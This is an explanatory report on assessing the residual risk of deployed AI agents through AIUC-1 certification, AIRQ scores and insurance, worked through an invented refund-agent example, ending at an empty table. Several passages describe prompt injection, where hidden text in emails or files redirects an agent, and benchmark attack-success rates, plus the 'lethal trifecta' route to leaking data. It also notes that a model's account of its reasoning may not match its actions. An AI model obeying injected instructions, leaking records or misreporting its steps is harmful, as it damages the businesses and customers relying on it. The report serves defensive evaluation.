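# Measuring and Certifying the Residual Risk of Deployed AI Agents

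## What residual risk means for an agent in use

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The term comes from security and corporate risk management, and companies now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a file. No set of safeguards stops every bad action, so a company that wants to use an agent has to judge how often it will still do harm and how much that harm will cost. Sellers, testers and insurers offer three products relevant to this judgement: a certificate, a graded score and an insurance policy. Each covers something different, and they are easily confused.

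### The agent and its deployment

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Many researchers call this software the harness. It passes instructions and documents to the model, stores what the agent should remember, enforces permissions and executes the actions the model picks.

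A deployment is one agent as a particular organisation runs it, with its model version, instructions, tools, permissions and data. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) use the deployment as their unit of analysis, rather than the vendor, product or model. They identify each deployment by recording at least the model and its version, the harness and its settings, the list of tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the person accountable and when all this was in force. They chose this unit because they consider an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems.

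The following example and its figures are invented. A retailer runs a customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds. The agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. An ordinary wrong refund costs the retailer $120, and a leak of customer data would cost it $5 million.

Such a case involves five parties. The vendor builds the agent, often on top of another company's model, and sells it. The buyer, here the retailer, decides whether to deploy the agent and bears the losses. An assessor tests or scores the agent. An auditor checks evidence about it against a written standard. An insurer promises to pay part of a loss in return for a premium. The roles can overlap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, publishes a standard for agents, runs technical tests on them and issues the certificates, while outside auditors examine the safeguards. AIUC's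 *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also leaves the decision to deploy with the institution that uses the agent.

### Why testing the model does not settle the matter

Vendors can often show test results for the model inside their agent. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under proper control. AIUC sells deployment assessments and discloses this interest, so its argument alone should not settle the question. There is also independent evidence, mostly from prompt injection attacks.

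Prompt injection is text hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect what the agent does. It can work because the model receives both its real instructions and the outside material as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them.

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) built 128 simulated tasks in which an honest request from a user leads the agent to a document, message or settings file containing a hostile instruction. They ran 14 combinations of model and harness through every task three times and counted how often the attacker's goal was achieved. With the model GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs on the harness OpenClaw, 23.8% on Hermes and 12.6% on Nanobot. The agent completed 92.9% of the honest tasks on Nanobot and 95.3% on OpenClaw, so doing less work does not explain why it was safer on Nanobot. Of the models tested,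 GLM-5.2 was the safest on Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest on OpenClaw and Hermes.

The same experiment also shows why a model's ability to identify risks is a poor substitute for a safeguard. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they present the source of a text and the authority behind it, though they say that comparing individual runs does not prove the cause. Results also varied by harness in another benchmark, *AgentS4D* (2026), which covered 20 combinations of model and harness. No harness had the lowest rate of successful attacks with all five models.

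Other results suggest that the harness matters less. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, ran 13 models in three harnesses on the same 100 tasks. The main measure of unsafe behaviour averaged 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0% in the three harnesses, and the models ranked in much the same order in each (rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 is an identical order). *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models, with and without surrounding software. Two of the three software designs changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into pieces and sends them to separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points.

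Results for individual models can differ widely from these averages. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the question-splitting design made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, even though the average effect of two designs was close to zero. His tests consist of questions and answers on topics such as bias and truthfulness, and do not cover what happens when an agent has access to a payment tool.

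A model test is useful because it often gives a fair idea of which of two models is safer to build on. But ranking two models doesn't establish how much residual risk there is with either one. That depends partly on the buyer's choices, which no model test can include. If the retailer lets its agent open only the record of the customer it is talking to, one bad conversation can expose one record. But if an agent using the same model can search the whole customer database, one bad conversation may be enough to cause the $5 million leak.

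### Inherent risk and residual risk

NIST's glossary entry on *Inherent Risk*, borrowed from a framework for corporate risk management, describes it as the risk an organisation faces when management has taken no direct action to alter its severity. NIST's glossary entry on *residual risk* defines it as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". These measures, also called controls, are safeguards that prevent, limit or detect harm, such as a spending limit or a log.

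A company can apply a control that does not work. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems that nobody has yet tried in practice, therefore counts only tested controls when assessing residual risk. The evaluator either records an upper bound on the risk or states that there is no estimate, and never treats a blank as zero. The inherent risk grade stays the same however good the controls are, so that an agent with access to dangerous tools continues to get close attention.

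It helps to split the path to a loss into steps, as Srivastava does:

expected loss per conversation = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average cost of the harm

Controls mostly act on the middle term. Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer's agent attempts a wrong refund in one conversation out of 200. That makes 5,000 attempts a year and, at $120 each, an inherent loss of $600,000. The retailer then adds a check outside the model that blocks four out of five wrong refunds. The agent fails as often as before, but only 1,000 wrong refunds go through, so the residual loss is $120,000.

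The benefit of adding a second check that also misses one wrong refund in five depends on whether the two checks miss the same cases. If their misses are independent, only 200 wrong refunds a year get past both, and the loss falls to $24,000. But if both rely on the same faulty order record, they may miss exactly the same cases, in which case 1,000 still get through and the second check stops none of them. The individual miss rates are not enough to determine which is true, so Srivastava allows for the whole range between these extremes unless a test has shown that the controls fail independently.

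There are also gaps that nobody has thought to measure. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, gives the example of prompt injection filters that are trained on past attacks and may miss new ones. It also describes risks that arise only when two abilities combine. An agent that can only read customer records or only send email is limited in what it can leak, but an agent that can do both could email those records to an outsider.

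Some harm occurs without any failure. The agent may correctly apply a refund policy that is unfair to some customers, or a customer may lie about a missing parcel and collect money under the rules. For this reason, Srivastava separates intended behaviour and misuse from technical failure. A test that counts only the agent's mistakes will miss both kinds of harm.

### Expected annual loss, and the loss that comes once

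The usual summary of a risk in money is the expected annual loss:

expected annual loss = harmful events per year × average cost of one event

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to company-wide risk management, calls the cost of one event the single loss expectancy. Multiplying this by the number of events expected in a year gives the annualized loss expectancy. Calculating the yearly total corrects the common error of noticing disasters but overlooking smaller, regular losses. A moderate loss every week can add up to more than a major loss that rarely happens.

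The same multiplication can mislead in the other direction. In one of NIST's worked examples, experts estimate a 60% chance of an attack on a payroll system and a most likely cost of $2.0 million if it succeeds, so the company records an exposure of $1.2 million. The company would not lose that amount in any scenario in the example, because a successful attack costs between $1.7 million and $2.4 million, and otherwise the cost is zero.

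The contrast is much sharper for the refund agent. The 1,000 wrong refunds above have an expected loss of $120,000 a year. Suppose, again only for the arithmetic, that the chance of a data leak is 2.4% a year. At $5 million, the leak also has an expected annual loss of $120,000, so the two risks are equal on paper.

| | Wrong refunds | Data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed frequency | 1,000 a year | 2.4% chance a year |
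| Cost of one event | $120 | $5 million |
| Expected annual loss | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| A typical year | about $112,000 to $128,000 | $0 |
| A bad year | slightly more | $5 million |

The retailer can treat the refunds as a running cost. If they occur independently, the total varies little from year to year, and a few months of records are enough to estimate it. The leak costs nothing in most years, but when it happens it costs 42 times its annual average. With a 2.4% chance of a leak each year, a retailer has a 78% chance of going ten years without one. If the true chance were 4.8%, it would still have a 61% chance of doing so. Ten years without a leak are therefore weak evidence that the rate is 2.4% rather than 4.8%, although the higher rate doubles the expected loss.

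The expected loss from a leak is $120,000 for both a retailer with $2 billion in the bank and one with $2 million, but only the first could absorb an actual leak. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate figure, the stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, with the assumptions written down and no probability attached. The company then has to decide whether it could survive that scenario. More refined measures of extreme losses require a credible distribution of losses, and Srivastava would have evaluators leave them out when there isn't one.

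Small losses can add up to a large one if they share a cause. If a faulty update led the refund agent to pay out wrongly in one conversation out of 20, and the retailer took a week to notice, there would be about 960 wrong refunds totaling about $115,000, almost as much as in a normal year. The range in the table applies only if wrong refunds are independent of each other, which they aren't when the same fault causes them.

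All these sums include only the buyer's money. The people whose data leaked also have losses, and the $5 million includes only the part of those losses that the retailer has to compensate.

### Three statements a buyer may be offered

A certificate states that an agent met a fixed set of requirements at a given time and within a stated scope, meaning the versions, tools and uses that the assessment covered. The main example for agents is certification against AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC publishes. Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies against the standard, describes it as an evaluation of specific agent deployments against a structured set of controls. The refund agent, for example, might be required to use only approved tools and stay within set transaction limits. Meeting that requirement is a good sign, but it does not show whether wrong refunds get through once in 1,000 conversations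 or once in 10,000. AIUC writes that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

A graded score rates an agent on a scale, with a number or a letter, so a buyer can compare it with others. AIRQ and RiskRubric are schemes of this type. Schemes differ in what they measure, so the buyer has to check what a score covers. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored 13 agents from 0 to 100, with a mean of 53.5. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0, chiefly because of its high autonomy, powerful tools and access to internal data. These factors mostly describe what an agent could do, so the score is closer to a measure of inherent risk than of residual risk. The paper also identifies a high-risk group based on autonomy and tools, and describes membership as a signal for closer review and "not a safety verdict".

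An insurance policy determines who pays for a loss. In return for a premium, the insurer covers part of it, usually above an initial amount that the insured bears and up to a limit. If the retailer insures itself against the leak, the chance of a leak is still 2.4% on the day the policy starts. Srivastava therefore records insurance as a transfer of risk, not as a reduction in harm. Insurance can still reduce losses indirectly. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that it "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because insurers track what goes wrong and can often demand certain precautions. Whether the retailer's leak becomes less likely then depends on which precautions the insurer demands and whether they work.

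## How an agent passes AIUC-1

AIUC-1 consists of a public list of requirements and a procedure for checking whether an agent meets them. The list is fairly precise about which safeguards a company must have, but much less precise about how well they must work, which a buyer needs to know to estimate residual risk.

### What the standard requires

AIUC attached the 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 to its response to the Financial Stability Board. That release has 51 requirements in six domains. The numbering covers 53 because AIUC has merged two requirements into others.

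| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another (A005) |
| B. Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authority (B006) |
| C. Safety | 12 | Prevent outputs outside the agent's purpose (C004) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does (E015) |
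| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks (F001) |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for an outside party to test how the agent behaves. These tests cover hostile inputs such as prompt injection (B001), harmful outputs (C010), outputs outside the agent's purpose (C011), other risks the company has listed (C012), invented facts (D002) and tool calls (D004). Most of the other requirements ask for safeguards, policies, plans and records. For the two requirements in the last domain, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the agent itself may never be tested on these points.

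C002 requires the company to test its own agent before release. AIUC mentions residual risk there as an example of what the company might evaluate before signing off, but prescribes no method for evaluating it.

The requirements that apply to an agent depend on what it can do, how its makers built it and where it runs. A requirement to generate secure code (B010), for example, matters a great deal for a coding agent but hardly at all for one that issues refunds. Other requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), giving users a way to stop or redirect the agent (C009) and running a quality management system (E013). A refund agent can therefore be certified without anyone reviewing its high-risk outputs, so a buyer who wants that review has to ask whether the vendor selected C007.

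AIUC divides each requirement into controls, the individual safeguards or documents that an auditor looks for. AIUC's public registry lists which controls are mandatory and which are supplemental. The July release gives no total number of controls, and any total would depend on how one counts. It describes roughly 180 activities that a company "should" or "may" carry out, but one control can cover several activities. For example, all three activities under D004 go into a single test report.

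AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against it. A certificate issued in December 2026 may therefore be based on a later release than the July one, so a buyer comparing two certified agents should check which release each met.

### From scoping to certificate

The company that applies is usually the vendor. It deals with both AIUC and an outside audit firm.

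| Step | Who does it | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The company and its auditor | A defined scope and a list of the evidence needed |
| Gap assessment and repair | AIUC's team with the company | Collected evidence, and fixes for missing safeguards |
| Technical testing | AIUC | Test reports |
| Audit of the evidence | An accredited outside firm | An audit report |
| Decision | AIUC | The certificate and a badge |
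| Retests | AIUC, at least every three months | New test reports |
| Reassessment | AIUC and the auditor, once a year | A renewed certificate, if the agent passes |

A company with several agents must first choose which to submit. Schellman finds that companies typically start with the riskiest, meaning those that make the most decisions on their own, can access the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. The auditor then defines the scope. Sensiba does this by reviewing the system's architecture, identifying the people involved and establishing what evidence it will need. If the vendor of the refund agent submits a version that can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, the certificate will not cover a version that can search the whole customer database, even if both run on the same model.

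Next, AIUC's team reviews the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures, and helps the company fill any gaps. This creates a conflict of interest, because AIUC will later test and certify the agents it helped prepare. The help also benefits the buyer, because an agent that gains a spending limit during this step, for example, becomes safer.

AIUC then runs the technical tests. Fieldguide (2026), which sells certified agents for audit and advisory work, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. The outside auditor checks whether the safeguards exist and operate. Sensiba describes reviewing production code, configuration and logs. This matters because a written policy that caps refunds has little effect unless the running software enforces the cap.

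Accounts differ on the order of the steps. Sensiba puts the review of code before the adversarial tests, while Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by a certified vendor of customer-service agents, puts the final audit report last. In either case, the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which reviews the material and decides whether to grant the certificate.

Schellman estimates that the process takes most companies four to eight weeks. Fin says four to ten, depending on how well the company already governs its AI. Fin also says that the certificate is valid for 12 months and that keeping it requires technical tests at least every three months. Both figures are consistent with AIUC's own documents. The July release sets the three-month interval for each type of outside test, and AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board refers to an annual reassessment.

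### An unauthorised refund, from requirement to evidence

AIUC uses a refund to illustrate how a requirement leads to evidence. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. D003 requires the company to prevent such actions, and D004 requires an outside party to test whether it has succeeded. AIUC lists five pieces of evidence:

- the configuration that authorises tools and validates calls to them (D003.1)
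- limits on the rate or size of transactions (D003.2)
- records of the agent's tool calls (D003.3)
- human approval for sensitive actions, if the company selects this supplemental control (D003.4)
- a report on tests that attempted unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope (D004.1).

myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an entry in a catalogue of compliance requirements, lists D004 as mandatory. In AIUC's example, the final report also records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, the residual risk and the conditions of approval.

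AIUC advises financial institutions to rely on records of actions and their results rather than on a model's account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took. For the refund agent, the useful record is therefore the payment call, with its amount and order number, and any approval. The agent's explanation of why the customer deserved the money is much weaker evidence.

Suppose the refund agent has a limit of $200 per refund. An auditor can find the limit in the configuration and search the logs for any payment above it. A tester can try to persuade the agent to pay out $5,000. If the payment system enforces the limit outside the model, the attempt fails no matter how persuasive the tester is. Together, these checks are good evidence that the agent won't make a single very large payment.

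They are poor evidence about ordinary wrong refunds, because a $120 refund is below the limit and the agent makes it with an approved tool. In the earlier example, the agent attempted 5,000 wrong refunds a year and a separate check blocked 4,000 of them. An auditor could confirm that this check exists and runs, but D003 does not specify what share of wrong refunds it must catch. A check that blocked only 1,000 could also meet D003's wording, and the retailer would then lose $480,000 a year instead of $120,000.

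The logs would help distinguish these two cases. Over an eight-week certification, the retailer's agent would handle about 150,000 conversations and let through about 150 wrong refunds with the better check, or about 600 with the worse one. To find them, someone would have to compare the refunds with the orders and the refund policy. Under D003, the company has to track tool calls and watch for unauthorised access and actions outside the agent's scope. It does not have to count refunds that the agent had the authority to make but should not have made.

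A vendor can partly close this gap. Under C001, the vendor draws up its own list of risks with severity levels, and under C012, outside testers examine high-risk outputs on that list at least every three months. If the vendor lists refunds that break the retailer's policy as a high risk, the testers should look for them. A buyer can ask to see the list and check whether it includes the mistakes that would cost the buyer most.

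The $5 million data leak gets more attention in AIUC-1. AIUC requires limits on the data an agent can reach (A003), separation between customers' data (A005) and safeguards against leaking personal details (A006). The outside tests under D004 also include attempts to reach restricted information. A buyer can therefore be more confident that someone has tested a certified agent for data leaks than that someone has measured its routine error rate.

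### What counts as failing a test

The July release contains no numerical pass mark. It does not specify how many attacks may succeed, or how often an agent may invent a fact or call the wrong tool, before AIUC refuses a certificate. The only performance percentage in the text is in an example under E004, which requires a company to define which changes to its agent need formal approval. The example is a change of 10% in either direction in the agent's evaluation results.

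The public descriptions of the tests sound stricter than this. According to the notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of Schellman, "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". This could mean that no attack may succeed, or that AIUC tolerates a certain number. With 2,000 tests, a rule that tolerates 1% would let an agent pass after 20 successful attacks, and the agent would receive the same certificate as under a rule that tolerates none.

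The severity of findings seems to matter more than their number. Under B001, companies set repair deadlines according to how serious a finding is, which suggests that a finding need not end the certification process. A principal at the accounting firm KPMG told CFO Dive that tests of its certified agent had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. That leaves open whether they found minor ones and what "major" means. C001 lets each company set its own severity levels to suit its tolerance for risk, and if the testers use those levels, two certified agents may have met different standards.

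On its sales page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British certification body BSI offers help in demonstrating that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Without a published threshold, a buyer cannot tell what "enough" means. Setting one threshold for all agents would be hard, since a wrong payment can do more harm than a wrong answer about opening hours. But AIUC could publish the criteria it applies to each type of test. Until it does, the acceptance criteria in an agent's own report are the best substitute, and a buyer has to ask the vendor for them. Even a clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of cases that the testers tried.

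### What the buyer can see

The badge shows that a certificate exists. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop AIUC-1, announced that certified companies could also add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries in its public STAR Registry of security assessments.

The detail is in the full audit report, which PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* lists among the results of the process, along with the certificate and the badge. The Zeno.FM notes give its length as 100 pages. The July release does not require vendors to show this report to buyers, and some requirements give them grounds for withholding material. Under B001, companies restrict access to records of adversarial tests, and under B003, they limit what they publish about how their systems work. These limits are reasonable because a list of attacks that nearly worked would help an attacker. A vendor could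 still show the report to a serious customer under a confidentiality agreement.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, recommends asking for the scope, the audit report and evidence from the latest quarterly retest. He points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An agent certified in January may have had three retests by December, and the certificate does not show their results.

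In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggests that a record of an assessment identify the configuration covered, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. AIUC offers this as guidance for financial institutions, not as a description of its own certificate, but any buyer could use it as a list of questions.

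The buyer also needs to know who is responsible for which safeguard. For instance, a vendor may supply the function that limits refunds but leave the retailer to set the amount. If the retailer never sets it, the vendor's certificate is of little help. AIUC-1 includes a control for documenting how the platform and the organisation deploying the agent divide these duties, but this control is optional (E017.3).

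### Certified agents and their scope

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to receive an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers only one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG's own professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material that colleagues can use. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests in areas including invented facts, conversations in high-risk fields, content safety and prompt injection. An agent that interviews staff poses different risks from one that pays out money to the public, so the retailer would learn little about a refund agent from this result.

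Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal who spoke to CFO Dive, said the certification is "evidence of rigor, but it doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity ...". She added that confidence would require continued monitoring, testing and human accountability. Her caution is more credible because KPMG had an incentive to praise its new certificate. She also thinks that not every agent needs independent certification, and that the amount of testing should depend on the agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact.

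The number of tests is also hard to interpret. KPMG counts just over 900, while Fieldguide describes certification as involving thousands of scenarios, but a higher total does not mean the agent is safer or the testing more demanding. Totals do not show how many tests were nearly identical, how many involved the agent's most dangerous tools, or how many the agent failed before it was fixed. A buyer of the refund agent would learn more from 200 varied attempts to obtain a false refund than from 2,000 tests that rarely involve the payment tool.

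KPMG's announcement also names Cursor and Lovable, which make coding tools, and Harvey and Fin among the certified companies, but gives no test counts for them. The software company BlackLine joined the list in November and describes itself as the first platform for agent-run financial operations to be certified (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

Scope needs particular care with platforms, because each customer connects its own tools and data. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates alone do not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. If the retailer builds its refund agent on a certified platform, it still has to test that agent.

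### ISO 42001, SOC 2 and the partnership with the accountants

Vendors often present AIUC-1 alongside ISO 42001 and SOC 2, two older forms of assurance that mainly concern the company rather than the behaviour of one agent. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that an accredited body first reviews the management system's documents and design, then examines whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits in between. SOC 2 is a report giving an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 2 report covers how the controls operated over a period, often several months. For the refund agent, ISO 42001 could show that the vendor has a process for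 assessing the agent's risks, and SOC 2 that it properly controls which employees can reach customer data. Under AIUC-1, someone also tries to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look for ISO 42001 as well as AIUC-1.

Until recently, vendors collected these documents separately. Fieldguide, for example, already had an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it added AIUC-1. In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the SOC 2 criteria, announced a joint offering. It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A buyer can then get evidence about the vendor's general security and the agent's behaviour together.

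Testing an agent and auditing its vendor's controls cover different risks. Tests can show that the agent falls for prompt injections, while an audit can find that a former employee still has access to the vendor's database and could leak data. Combining the two does not produce a failure rate, because a SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion on controls and the July release of AIUC-1 has no numerical pass mark.

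*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA and AIUC describe their joint "assurance certification" as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. In July, AIUC had urged the Financial Stability Board to distinguish "assurance" from "certification", since assurance about a deployment, unlike a certificate, requires an assessment of whether the controls suit that use and, where relevant, work. Buyers of the joint offering should therefore ask whether the assessors examined the agent as the buyer will run it.

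The partnership may also bring in more auditors, since accounting firms already carry out SOC 2 examinations. AIUC-1 had few auditors at the start. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised one in February, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. The SOC 2 half of the offering may change soon, because the AICPA has proposed new criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

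## How graded scores and their confidence ratings are computed

An AIUC-1 certificate looks the same whether an agent passed easily or barely. A graded score can distinguish the two, but someone has to decide how much each strength and weakness counts, and those choices can affect the score as much as the facts about the agent do.

AIRQ, published by the AI security firm Adversa AI, gives an agent a numerical score based on public documents about it. The Cloud Security Alliance designed RiskRubric to score AI systems by testing them. Both schemes also account for how well supported a score is, but they use very different methods to assess this.

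### What AIRQ measures

Adversa AI scores agents without testing them. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a process in which AI programs collect vendors' documentation, vulnerability reports and security research, compile a profile of each agent, calculate its scores and check them against the evidence. People then review whatever the programs flagged and approve the final results. Each agent receives three component scores:

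- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, measures how easily an attacker could compromise the agent. It covers ten factors, including users' messages, outside content, memory and tools.
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10, measures how much damage a compromised agent could do. Its six factors are running code, reaching files, using the network, holding credentials, acting without approval and changing live infrastructure.
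- Defence (D), from 0 to 15, is the sum of five scores from 0 to 3, for input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring.

The factors in A have different weights, with tool execution at 15% and output handling at only 7%. Adversa AI acknowledges that such weights "encode an editorial judgment", so another firm could reasonably choose different ones and rank the same agents differently.

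Adversa AI scores each agent with its default settings. It notes optional safeguards in the agent's profile but gives no credit for them. An approval step that users can switch off with a single command earns at most one point out of three, however detailed its rules are. This suits a buyer who will run the product as shipped, but the published score may understate how well a deployment is protected if, for example, a retailer sets its own refund limit.

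A minimum of 4.8 also applies to A for any agent that reads outside content, can reach private data and can send information out, even if it has good safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", because together they let malicious instructions in a document make the agent leak private data. The refund agent has all three abilities, since it reads customers' messages, opens order records and writes replies.

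Its blast radius, B, would be small. Suppose it cannot run code, reach files or change infrastructure. On the 0-to-4 scales for the other three factors, it might get 1 for restricted network access, 2 for access to some credentials and 3 for issuing refunds around the clock with only optional approval. Adversa AI's weights then give a B of about 2.4. None of the six factors measures how many customer records an agent can open, so an agent that can search the whole customer database could get the same B as one that sees a single record at a time, although the $5 million leak is far more likely with the first.

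### Combining three scores into one

Adversa AI combines the components with this formula:

AIRQ = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

The fraction adjusts B up or down according to the agent's defences. When D is 7, the fraction equals 1, so AIRQ equals B. A lower D makes AIRQ smaller than B, and a higher D makes it larger. The adjustment for a given D is stronger when A is large, because defences matter more for an agent that is easy to attack.

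For an agent with A = 6 and B = 7, the score is 7 × (30/7 + 5) / 11 = 5.91 if D is 5, and 7 × (54/7 + 5) / 11 = 8.09 if D is 9. Adversa AI suggests reading 6 or more as "minimal risk", 5 to 6 as "low", 4 to 5 as "medium", 3 to 4 as "high" and below 3 as "critical", so the stronger defences move this agent from low to minimal risk.

The requirement for adequate defence is modest, at 7 of the 15 available points. Because D is a sum, strong safeguards can make up for missing ones. For example, an agent with no input or output filters can reach 7 with full marks for isolation and monitoring and one point for limits on actions.

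### How evidence changes the scores

Adversa AI rates each attack surface factor from 0 to 4 according to the agent's design. It then adds a penalty if someone has published an attack on that agent.

| Published evidence for the factor | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| An attack described but not demonstrated on this agent | 0.5 |
| An attack demonstrated in research | 1.0 |
| A registered vulnerability of moderate severity | 1.5 |
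| A registered vulnerability of high severity, a real incident, or an attack that needs no click by the user | 2.0 |

No factor can exceed 5 after the penalty. A is the weighted average of the factors, rescaled so that 5 becomes 10. An agent rated 3 on every factor has A = 6 if nobody has published an attack on it. If researchers have demonstrated an attack on every factor, A rises to 8.

An unstudied agent gets no penalty, so it can look safer than an identical agent that researchers have examined closely. Adversa AI reduces this problem by excluding agents with too little public evidence to score most of the factors. The problem can still arise for individual factors, and it probably hurts well-known products most because they attract more researchers.

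When defences are strong (D above 7), a larger attack surface (A) raises the AIRQ score instead of lowering it. With B = 7 and D = 5, raising A from 6 to 8 lowers the score from 5.91 to 5.77, but with D = 9 the same change raises it from 8.09 to 8.23. The penalty for demonstrated attacks can therefore, by itself, improve an agent's overall score. If an attack also showed that a safeguard fails, Adversa AI could lower D, which might outweigh the gain.

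For defences, weak evidence limits how many points a safeguard can get. A safeguard that outsiders can verify, for example through published tests or open code, can get all 3 points. One that Adversa AI infers from the agent's design can get at most 1, and one with no evidence gets 0.

The rule for safeguards that only the vendor has documented is unclear. Adversa AI's table caps them at 2, but in the text the firm writes that closed-source agents with "strong but unverifiable controls cannot score above 1". Perhaps detailed documentation earns 2 and a bare claim only 1, but the firm does not make that distinction clearly. If the vendor has documented all five safeguards and nobody else has checked them, D can reach 10 under the rule in the table but only 5 under the rule in the text. With A = 6 and B = 7, the agent scores 8.64 or 5.91.

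In Adversa AI's own summary, *The AI risk quadrant for agents*, Sergey (2026) writes that AIRQ "scores the claim and the proof separately". An agent's profile may show them separately, but the caps combine them in D. One point for output filtering can mean that the filter is basic, or that it is excellent but the vendor has published nothing about it. Depending on which is true, the vendor could need to improve the filter or only its documentation.

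Certificates also affect D, although Adversa AI writes that they do not enter the calculation. A vendor needs a certification such as SOC 2, AIUC-1 or FedRAMP (the US government's approval scheme for cloud services) to get full marks for monitoring. A certificate that completes the monitoring requirements can visibly raise the AIRQ score, since each extra point of D adds 0.55 for the agent with A = 6 and B = 7.

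Disagreement between raters matters just as much. Adversa AI accepts that two raters may score the same agent differently, and it has low confidence in its input- and output-filter scores, which often rest on inference or vendors' claims. A one-point difference on one filter changes the example agent's score by more than half the width of a risk band. Publishing AIRQ scores to two decimal places therefore greatly overstates their precision.

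### Why greater possible damage raises the score

The formula multiplies everything by B, the damage a compromised agent could do. Oddly, this means that an undefended agent is rated as riskier if an attacker could do less with it. With A = 5 and D = 0, an agent with B = 8 scores 4.0, or "medium risk", while an agent with B = 2 scores 1.0, or "critical risk". Even with maximum defences (D = 15), the agent with B = 2 scores only 3.1, or "high risk", which is still a worse rating than that of the undefended agent with B = 8.

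Adversa AI intends its score to fall when an agent has few capabilities, even if the agent is well protected. It describes the score as a measure of how much "AI Risk Appetite" an agent supports, meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when defences match the exposure. An agent that can do almost nothing is safe but not very useful, and a company choosing between agents to automate complex work may want a number that accounts for both safety and usefulness.

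The objection is that the formula treats B as a measure of usefulness, when B measures what an agent has permission to access. An agent with full access to a computer gets a high B whether it completes 95% of its tasks or 5%. The risk labels make this worse, because most readers will take "critical risk" to mean that an agent is dangerous. *AgentRiskBOM* treats autonomy and powerful tools as sources of risk, so they raise an agent's risk score, but in the AIRQ composite the same traits can improve its label.

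The refund agent shows how misleading the label can be. With B at 2.4 and defences that Adversa AI considers adequate, the agent scores 2.4 and counts as a critical risk. If A stays at the minimum of 4.8, even perfect defences would raise the score only to about 3.7, which counts as high risk. The retailer could also improve the score by giving the agent more credentials or wider network access, but a better score would be a very bad reason to do so. For residual risk, the separate values of A, B and D are much more useful than the composite.

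### What the AIRQ scores show about 100 agents

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, applied the method to 100 agents in ten classes and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Attack surface | Defence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
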